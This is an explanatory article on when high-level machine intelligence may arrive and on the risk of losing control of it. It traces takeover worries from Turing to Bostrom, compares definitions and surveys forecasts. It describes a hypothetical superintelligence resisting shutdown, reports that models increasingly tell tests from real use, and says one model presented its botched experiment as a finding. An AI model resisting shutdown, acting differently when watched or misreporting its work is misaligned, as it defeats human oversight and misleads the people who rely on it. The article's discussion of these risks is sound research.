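# High-level machine intelligence: when it is expected, and the risk of reaching it before it can be controlled

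## Where do the idea of human-level machines and the worry about control come from?

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The term dates from a survey of AI experts in 2012 and 2013, but people have expected machines of human ability since the first computers of the 1940s. That expectation raised two questions: when machines will match people, and whether people will still be able to direct them once they do. Forecasters work mainly on the first question and AI safety researchers on the second. Both groups worry that HLMI may arrive before anyone knows how to keep it under human direction.

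Most AI today is a model, which is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings developers adjust, by training it on examples, until its outputs are useful. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so developers cannot find out what it will do just by reading the program. On its own, a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI agent is a model with tools and a task. It picks a step, carries it out (for example, by running a program or searching the web), and uses the result to pick the next step, sometimes for hours without help from a person.

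Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Control is broader and includes all the methods people use to keep a system doing what they intend and to be able to correct or stop it. These methods include alignment, monitoring the system's work, limiting its access and keeping a way to shut it down. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter greatly. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer is not an example, because its user can ignore the answer and its developer can withdraw the chatbot.

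### From Turing to Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, discussed both human-level machines and the problem of controlling them in 1951. In a passage that Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, he asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. He thought that even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, the species would feel greatly humbled. In a less hopeful passage from the same year, which Muehlhauser (2012) reproduces in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

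The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described one way that could happen in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued against the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put into it, so its makers can always step in and change its course. His counter-example was a checkers (draughts) program that used past games to adjust the weight it gave to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

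Wiener granted that people could probably understand any machine eventually, but a machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it is doing, when criticism is no longer of any use. He imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity. The owner could stop it on any day, but may go bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that human understanding of machines must advance in step with their performance. Where people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they must be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

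This argument holds even if machines never become more intelligent than people, because it depends only on their speed. A bankrupt bottle maker can usually start again, but Wiener also gave an example that allowed no second attempt. Programmers could train a machine for push-button war only on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener expected the danger to grow with the machines' ability. He compared their owners to a slaveholder who wants a slave to be both intelligent and wholly obedient, and thought nobody could have both in full.

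I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He used "ultraintelligent" to mean far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The usual term is now "superintelligence", which means AI far better than the best humans in practically every field.

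Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are. It could design still better machines, which could do the same in turn. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers often leave out this condition.

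The condition is close to circular, because people could rely on a machine's advice about how to control it only if it were already docile, and making it docile is why they would want the advice. The argument for the explosion also doesn't establish how fast it would happen. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or might have to wait for experiments and new hardware, in which case the same steps would take decades. Researchers now call the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it the takeoff, and they still dispute how long it would last. Its length matters for control because a slow takeoff would leave people time to notice and correct mistakes. Barrat reports, on the word of Good's long-time assistant, that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

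### The poll of 1972

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field of machine intelligence. Donald Michie was a leading figure in the field and directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University. The poll asked how many years it would take for a computer to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. The answers split roughly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, according to *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects such polls. The same poll asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents nevertheless expected machine intelligence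 to enrich human intellectual and cultural life.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, trace the forecasting of human-level AI back to this poll. The poll is weak evidence about dates. In his article, Michie says little about how he found his respondents, and he presents the results as samples of subjective opinion, for lack of any objective basis. Those who answered "20 years" were predicting 1992, and they were wrong; those who answered "50 years" were predicting 2022. The poll is more useful as a record of attitudes. It shows that a machine takeover was a respectable subject among specialists half a century ago, and that they disagreed about the possibility as widely as they did about the date.

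Michie had asked the same questions in June 1972 at a small meeting on Lake Como, in Italy, about the social implications of machine intelligence. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructs the meeting from archives. The ten participants listed risks that included "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", much the same as Wiener's worry. They also listed cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence, and the help that intelligent machines might give to political megalomaniacs. Michie's article describes how people might lose control. City dwellers could come to depend on automatic networks for electricity, traffic, banking and policing, until nobody fully understood those networks or could control them. The remedies he mentions include audits of computer programs and research on programs that can understand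 other programs.

The group took no action on any of this. It jointly concluded that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, considered it too early to speculate. McCarthy also expected AI to help people foresee the consequences of their policies, a hope similar to Good's. Powell calls the claim that it was too early disingenuous. She argues that the participants were willing to make forecasts and had reason to fear for their funding, because a critical report to the British government was about to turn money away from Michie's kind of research. In the participants' defence, researchers later largely abandoned the methods of 1972 in favour of neural networks, the technology behind today's models, so safeguards designed for the older programs might have been of little use.

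### Bostrom and the control problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, built his case on the question of whether control can wait. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) begins with a fable about sparrows who want an owl to help them build their nests. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. The elder replies that finding an owl's egg will be hard enough and that taming can come later, and the flock flies off to search. The two or three who stay behind to work on taming find it extremely difficult, especially with no owl to practise on.

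Bostrom defines the control problem as the problem of how to control what a superintelligence would do. He argues that people must put a control method in place before a system becomes superintelligent, and that the method has to work in the first system that reaches that level. They would probably get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent them from replacing it or changing its preferences.

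A superintelligent machine could resist being switched off without being malicious. Bostrom (2014), in the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, gave the example of a superintelligent agent whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not make paperclips while off. Turing's remedy of cutting the power looks much less reliable against such an agent, because it could foresee the attempt as easily as people can plan it, and could take precautions.

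Bostrom's argument depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. It is strongest if one system gets so far ahead that nobody can check it, which he calls a decisive strategic advantage. In a slow takeoff, several systems of similar ability might emerge and hold one another back, although he regarded this as an imperfect safeguard. The argument also assumes that people can make real progress on control before they have a superintelligence to study, and the sparrows' difficulty shows that he knew this was in doubt. In a TED talk that the Daily Grail quotes, Bostrom described making the machine safe as a challenge on top of building it. The risk is that somebody builds the machine without making it safe. He wanted a solution ready by the time people need it, but allowed that they might not be able to complete it in advance.

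None of this depends on superintelligence being near. Bostrom thought it was "somewhat likely" to arrive this century, and warned that many of the points in his book were probably wrong.

### How to read a forecast of the date

Michie's graph grouped respondents by a number of years, but a single number doesn't show how sure a person is. Bostrom urged people to spread probability over a wide range of possible arrival dates. In many surveys since then, respondents have done so, usually by giving three years. The 10% year is the year by which the respondent thinks there is a 10% chance that the machines will have arrived, and the 50% and 90% years are defined the same way.

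At three AI conferences in 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked, among other questions, when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI systems that could together do 90% of the tasks people do for pay, a lower bar than HLMI. The median answers were 10, 25 and 50 years, or roughly 2028, 2043 and 2068. A person who gave those three answers would be putting a 10% chance on arrival by 2028, 40% on 2028 to 2043, 40% on 2043 to 2068, and 10% on a later date or never, so it would be a mistake to say that they predict 2043.

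The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and combined the curves, using medians, into one aggregate probability curve for the whole group. Using medians makes a large difference. The mean of the 50% answers was about 65 years, compared with a median of 25, because some respondents gave very distant dates.

For people preparing control methods, the early part of such a curve matters at least as much as the middle. If they plan to be ready in the year when the forecast probability reaches 50%, the forecast implies an even chance that they will be too late.

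### AI at the end of 2026

AI has changed a great deal since the chatbots of 2023. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, described agents that could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Leading systems had also reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, yet still failed at some simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture. Ten months later, these measures are out of date, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Control has not become easier to check. The report found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. How close such systems are to high-level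 machine intelligence (HLMI) depends on how the term is defined.

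## What counts as high-level machine intelligence?

Surveys of experts have used at least four definitions of HLMI since 2012, and a machine could meet one but not another. Readers of an HLMI forecast therefore need to know which tasks the machine must do, how well, and at what price. Related terms, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, refer to still other levels of ability.

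### The wordings since 2012

Earlier polls used different milestones. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, and 41% of the 123 people who answered chose "never". In 2009, Seth Baum and two colleagues asked 21 people about three milestones: passing a Turing test (convincing a person in conversation that the machine is human), passing the school exams of a nine-year-old, and doing research at the level of a Nobel Prize. The dates given for an even chance were 2040 for the Turing test, 2030 for the exams and 2045 for the research, so the choice of milestone alone could move the date by 15 years.

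In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reviewed these polls and explained why they coined a new term for their own survey of 2012 and 2013. Existing terms, such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence", would have linked the questionnaire to particular groups and opinions. They also avoided "human-level" because some potential respondents object to the notion. They defined an HLMI as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The definition depends only on what the machine can do, not on how it works inside or whether it thinks as people do.

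One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained what they meant by "most". It could mean most of the professions on a list, or the professions that most working people do. Drivers, cleaners and shop assistants take up only a few lines of such a list but make up a large part of the workforce. A machine that could do everything except a few very common jobs might therefore meet the definition on the first reading but not on the second.

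In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues started from that definition and made it harder to meet. They wanted to capture the widely discussed idea of "human-level" or "general" AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition replaced "most professions" with "every task" and "at least as well" with "better", and added the requirements that machines be cheaper than human workers and need no human help. Grace and colleagues pointed out that, other things being equal, surveys using a less demanding definition should produce earlier dates.

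Their respondents read two more instructions, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives in full. They were to ignore aspects of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. They were also to "think feasibility, not adoption", meaning what machines could do and not what people would let them do. The 2017 paper gives only the main sentence of the definition, but the feasibility instruction was already part of the 2016 survey. AI Impacts kept almost all the questions when it repeated the survey in 2022, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), used the same definition.

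In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked when machines would be "collectively able to perform almost all tasks" that are economically relevant, meaning more than 90% of them. The machines had to be "better than the median human paid to do that task". This definition specified how many tasks counted and whom the machines were compared with, both of which Müller and Bostrom had left open, and it dropped their condition on cost. The team called this "human-level" machine intelligence but kept the abbreviation HLMI, which now refers to two different thresholds.

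Zhang and colleagues kept the 2016 wording for people who had answered the earlier survey, so that they could compare each person's two answers. AI Impacts considers much of the other 2019 data not directly comparable with its own. Newly contacted researchers were asked about a less strict definition, but they gave an even chance of meeting it by 2060, whereas respondents in 2016 gave 2058 for the stricter one. Researchers may have become less optimistic between the surveys, or many respondents may have been thinking of very capable AI in general and not the exact definition.

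The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey returned to the strict wording but added the word "cognitive". Its question, which appears on the forecasting website Metaculus, concerns machines that can "accomplish every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question includes no reason for the change, which greatly narrows the definition. Plumbing, nursing and construction count only for the thinking they involve, so a machine could qualify without being able to handle physical objects.

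### Full automation, AGI and other milestones

Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the concept closest to HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group about it in the same surveys. They defined it as the point at which all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that "machines could be built to carry out the task" better and more cheaply than people. The *2016 ESPAI questions printout* from AI Impacts shows that, unlike in the HLMI question, respondents first had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. In 2023, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), the sciences (77) and healthcare (56), and none of the five most common groups was a manual trade.

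Respondents placed FAOL about 70 years later than HLMI, but logically it should come at the same time or soon after. An occupation is either a large task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, although they suggested that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

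AGI has no agreed threshold. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that "Greg says AGI is here", apparently meaning Greg Brockman, the company's president. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and skilled forecasters who answer regular questions about AI, works with a much more exact definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets it out in two conditions:

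- The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, someone better than about nine in ten of their colleagues, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, measured against how people performed in 2025.
- Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

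The system must also be on sale, which excludes anything that a company keeps to itself. The panellists forecast when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists. A footnote to the same publication describes the milestone differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version sets a higher standard of quality and has no limit on cost, so anyone who quotes the panel's date should say which version they mean.

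Transformative AI differs from all of these because people define it by its effects. The term usually means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. LEAP measures something similar with a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Because effects depend on adoption, a system that could do half of all tasks might be transformative long before HLMI if every company used it, while a system that could do everything might not be if governments kept it off the market.

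The automated coder is a much narrower milestone. It is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Forecasters care about it because software is a large part of AI research, so an automated coder could bring later milestones forward. AI research also includes work other than coding. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to list that work, divides what a leading AI company does into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far present systems automate it.

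Superintelligence requires a large margin over the best human workers, whereas HLMI requires only a small margin over human workers. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, quoted in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, gives scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills as examples and doesn't mention cost or manual work. A system could therefore be superintelligent without meeting the strict definition of HLMI, for example if it ran on a very expensive computer and had no robots.

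### Where the definitions differ

The table compares the definitions that are precise enough to break into components. Where a definition leaves a point open, the table gives the most natural reading.

| Definition | Which tasks? | Physical work? | Compared with whom? | At what cost? | Feasible or adopted? | One system or many? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom (2012–13) | Most professions | Yes | A typical human | Any | Must exist | One |
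| HLMI, Grace and colleagues (2016, 2022, 2023) | Every task | Yes | Human workers | Less than people | Feasible | Open |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues (same years) | Every occupation | Yes | Human workers | Less than people | Feasible | Many allowed |
| HLMI, Zhang and colleagues (2019) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Yes | The median person paid for the task | Any | Must exist | Many together |
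| HLMI, AI 2025 survey on Metaculus | Every cognitive task | No | Human workers | Less than people | Must exist | Open |
| AGI, LEAP (2026) | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | No | A 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times human cost | On sale | One |

For the narrower tasks in the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year, should it choose to. FAOL has a similar condition, as the machines don't have to exist as long as they "could be built". On this reading, FAOL could be reached before anybody had built the last few machines, and lorry drivers could still be at work years after their occupation became fully automatable.

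The number of systems matters more for control than for economics. An employer doesn't mind whether one general system or a thousand specialised ones do the work. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, however, is a single agent with one goal and a wide range of abilities. A collection of separate tools, each good at one job, could meet Zhang and colleagues' definition without including such an agent.

Whether a system counts as high-level machine intelligence depends heavily on how the definition is worded, as three imaginary systems show. The first does all desk work better and more cheaply than the best professionals, including proving famous theorems, but cannot do any manual job, such as wiring a house. The second does everything better than people but costs 100 times as much. The third does 95% of all tasks better and more cheaply than the best people but cannot do the other 5%.

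| Definition | All desk work but no manual work | Everything, at 100 times human cost | 95% of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Depends on "most" | Yes | Depends on which tasks are missing |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | No | No | No |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | No | No | No |
| HLMI, Zhang and colleagues | Almost certainly no | Yes | Yes |
| HLMI, AI 2025 survey | Yes | No | Only if the missing tasks are all manual |
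| AGI, LEAP | Yes | No | Depends on which tasks are missing |

The first system is the least far-fetched. Respondents to the 2023 survey thought that AI had an even chance of wiring a new house within 17 years, proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22, and solving long-standing problems in mathematics within 27. Three years later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a model that had already helped to solve long-open mathematical problems. Someone who thinks of intelligence as purely mental would call the first system HLMI, and it would also meet the AI 2025 survey's definition, which uses the word "cognitive". Under the 2016 wording, the same system could fall short for decades because of its limited manual skill.

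How much the second system matters depends on who would use it. No ordinary employer would pay 100 times a person's wage to use it. If its cost halved every year, it would take nearly seven years to become as cheap as a person, so the definitions with a cost limit would put HLMI that much later. But a government or a large company could afford to run a few copies for important work as soon as the system worked. For keeping the system under control, the date when it first works is probably more important than the date when it becomes as cheap as a person.

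How many occupations the third system can take over depends on how the missing 5% of tasks is spread among them. In an economy with 20 occupations of 20 tasks each, the machine cannot do 20 of the 400 tasks. If those 20 tasks make up a single occupation, the machine can take over the other 19, but if each occupation contains one of them, it cannot take over any occupation without a person's help, although its score is still 95%. The second pattern seems closer to how automation usually proceeds, with people keeping the parts of a job that machines do badly.

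### Fitting the definition to the question

Luke Muehlhauser complained about this variety in a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker. Muehlhauser wrote that published forecasts of HLMI rarely define the level of ability they predict, so it is unclear how to combine them, since they might concern radically different things.

To show what a precise version would look like, he put numbers on Müller and Bostrom's definition. The machine should be able to do 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It should do each at least as well as the median person in that job, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the person's cost. The very loose cost limit shows that he was asking what machines can do, not whether using them would be profitable.

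Muehlhauser then argued that the numbers should depend on the purpose. Someone studying the job market might ask about machines that can do 70% of occupations, with up to 12 months of training, at the same cost as a person. Someone studying loss of control could consider only the occupations that would help a system gain or keep power, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis. For these, he suggested matching a worker at the 90th percentile after one month of training, regardless of cost. A machine could reach that level before machines could replace cooks and electricians.

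Any definition that covers nearly all work has a further problem. Machine abilities are uneven, so by the time a system reaches human level in the last occupation, it will probably be far above human level in most of the others. A forecast of when machines will meet such a definition therefore depends on the slowest ability to reach human level. It is a poor guide to when the system first becomes dangerous, unless the dangerous abilities come last.

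Later surveys followed part of this advice. Grace and colleagues collected answers in May and June 2016, while Muehlhauser was still revising his text, and removed some vagueness by asking about "every" task. They also asked about narrower milestones (32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023) and four single occupations, including AI researcher. A reader worried about machines that improve themselves can use the answer about AI researchers instead of the one about HLMI. Zhang and colleagues added a percentage of tasks and a comparison with the median worker. The LEAP definition is closest to Muehlhauser's model. It specifies a share of tasks, a percentile and a multiple of human cost, but sets no limit on training.

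Those numbers are still more useful to an economist than to a safety planner. The LEAP definition leaves out systems that are not for sale and systems that cost more than five times as much as a person, though a developer could lose control of either kind. None of the general definitions in the tables specifies the occupations that Muehlhauser listed for loss of control, so forecasts of HLMI and AGI are at best indirect evidence about the danger he had in mind.

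### The best systems of late 2026

The leading systems at the end of 2026 do not meet the strict definitions of HLMI, which require machines to do every task better than people. Epoch AI found several ordinary desk tasks in its own office that the systems do worse.

In October 2026, Epoch gave six leading models 11 realistic tasks in five areas of its work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no help from a person, which fits the word "unaided" in the 2016 definition well. Staff then judged the output by the standards they apply to one another's work.

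The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models did 65% of the job. The points they earned may have been the easier ones, and a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work if a person had submitted it. When asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but drew a chart too crowded to read easily.

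Tasks can also drop off the list quickly. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the same test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step. Leaving this task out makes AI's overall result look slightly worse than it would on a complete sample of the work.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI ability. The tasks are cognitive, so the results count as much against the models meeting the AI 2025 definition as against their meeting that of Grace and colleagues. They also count against the models being AGI in LEAP's sense, since research is a non-physical occupation. Epoch's staff may well be better than most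 people in such jobs, but a researcher does not need to be at the 90th percentile to notice that an experiment was set up wrongly.

Evidence from other kinds of desk work is older or less direct. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in late 2025 and less than 5% by mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. The models of autumn 2026 should do better, but the score would have to rise enormously to reach the 90% that Zhang and colleagues require. Games give a cleaner comparison with people. Mantell and Stewart report that the best model won 20% of its games of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game, at the hardest setting, where top human players win an estimated 85%. Six months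 earlier, leading models had struggled to win even at the easiest setting.

Cost is harder to judge. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. That is only weak evidence that the model costs more than a worker, because a cheaper model would be good enough for many simple tasks.

Müller and Bostrom's definition leaves the most room for argument. A "typical human" has no training in law or programming, so on a literal reading the best models already outdo such a person in many desk professions. However, many other professions involve lifting, driving, cutting or caring for people, and Epoch's test covered none of that work. Of the four occupations in the surveys by Grace and colleagues, three (truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson) need a machine that can act in the physical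 world. Until robots can do this sort of work unaided, the models can meet Müller and Bostrom's definition only if "most" is read generously.

Models come closer to meeting looser definitions of high-level machine intelligence. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defined AGI for his own purposes as AI that is "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual work that people can do with a computer. He left out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he judged that Fable 5.2 "almost" met this definition.

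His examples show what was missing. Fable 5.2 read the public agendas of 201 local governments and used them to plan a business that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming public projects. The plan would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, but he suspected that a person would have to fill gaps for a few hours a week. The model also built a website that recreated a famously hard literature course. The first version was accurate but dull. The model could fix each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it found none of them itself.

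It is less clear whether anyone has an automated coder. Latent Space tested GPT-6 Astra on practical work and placed it in a new class of models that are fully capable AI engineers. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, and Kan and colleagues called its successor bad at software engineering. None of these results directly tests the definition, which concerns a choice a company would make between its engineers and its AI.

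AI performance is also uneven across the occupations that Muehlhauser chose for loss of control. In computer security, GPT-6 Astra achieved the maximum score on a test called ExploitBench, according to OpenAI, though this doesn't show that it can do a security specialist's job. In research, the models at Epoch could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments. A system could reach the 90th percentile in one of these fields well before it does so in the others.

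## When is HLMI expected?

In forecasts from 2026, the date by which HLMI or something close to it has a 50% chance of arriving ranges from the early 2030s to the late 2050s. The earlier dates come mostly from people who work on AI safety, and the later ones from a broader panel of experts. Some forecasters expect narrower milestones, such as an AI that could replace a company's AI researchers, as early as 2027. The large surveys of AI researchers go back further and show how expectations have changed, but their newest published results are from 2023.

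### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom received 170 replies to their 2012–2013 survey. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would be able to do most professions as well as a typical person, and a 90% chance by 2075. Their summary of the results gives a range of 2040 to 2050 for the 50% chance.

The first survey by Grace and colleagues was answered in 2016 by 352 researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. Their aggregate forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by about 2061, under the stricter definition, which covers every task. When AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022, 738 researchers replied, and the date moved only one year earlier, to 2060.

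For the 2023 survey, the team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading conferences and journals in the previous year, about 20,000 people. Of these, 2,778 (about 15%) took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about risk would not be especially likely to reply. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labour (FAOL).

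The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116; in the 2022 survey, the 50% year for FAOL was 2164. A journal published the results in 2025, but the answers date from autumn 2023.

The even-chance date for HLMI had therefore moved 13 years closer in a little over one year. Adding four more conferences and journals does not explain this, because Grace and colleagues found that the wider group held much the same opinions. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared between the two surveys and probably changed many people's minds. But for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the even-chance date moved only one year closer on average, and for 11 of them it moved further away. Researchers' general impression of AI seems to have changed much more than their view of the steps that lead to HLMI.

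The estimated date also depended on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the years in which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and their answers put the 50% chance in 2040, 17 years away. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and those answers implied a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two halves equal weight.

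Researchers may not know how much they disagree about when HLMI will arrive. Their individual forecasts varied widely, yet of 671 people asked how much their view of the date differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but has not yet published the results, which its *FAQ* describes as "coming soon". The series therefore does not yet show how the arrival of capable AI agents has changed researchers' expectations.

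### Smaller polls and panels

The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, which asked only about cognitive tasks, produced a median of 2030, much earlier than any of the researcher surveys.

In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on threats to humanity's survival polled attendees, including many leaders in AI safety. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. The question was about AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. As with FAOL, it was enough that such machines could be built. The median year for a 50% chance was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and all of them fell between 2027 and 2045. Forty-eight people also gave a year for a 25% chance, and their median was 2030.

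These respondents know the subject well, but they are a biased sample. Someone who expects HLMI in 2090 has less reason to make a career of AI safety and is less likely to attend a meeting like this.

The LEAP panel consists of experts (AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers) and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in the eighth round of the survey. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this if it did happen.

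The median expert put the probability of HLMI at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80% and gave a median year of 2047.

The experts' forecast gives AGI about a 40% chance (half of 80%) of existing by 2050 and about a 60% chance by 2065. On a straight line between those two points, the chance reaches 50% in about 2057, later than the headline date of 2050 might suggest. This is a rough calculation, because the median answers to two different questions do not combine exactly.

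The panel has nevertheless become more confident that AI will matter a great deal. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using Nate Silver's scale, on which electricity is level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

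### METR's time horizons

Much recent forecasting is based on measurements rather than opinion polls. The best-known measurement comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, records or estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and then gives the tasks to an AI model. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR can estimate the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The model's 80% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is much shorter.

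A time horizon of five hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person five hours. The model itself may need more or less time.

Time horizons have grown quickly, and for several years their growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of about 210 days over the long run, but 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 50% horizon was about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Experts on the LEAP panel had expected the best 80% horizon to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

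METR's estimates have become less precise as they have grown. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and it had often estimated, rather than measured, how long those tasks take humans.

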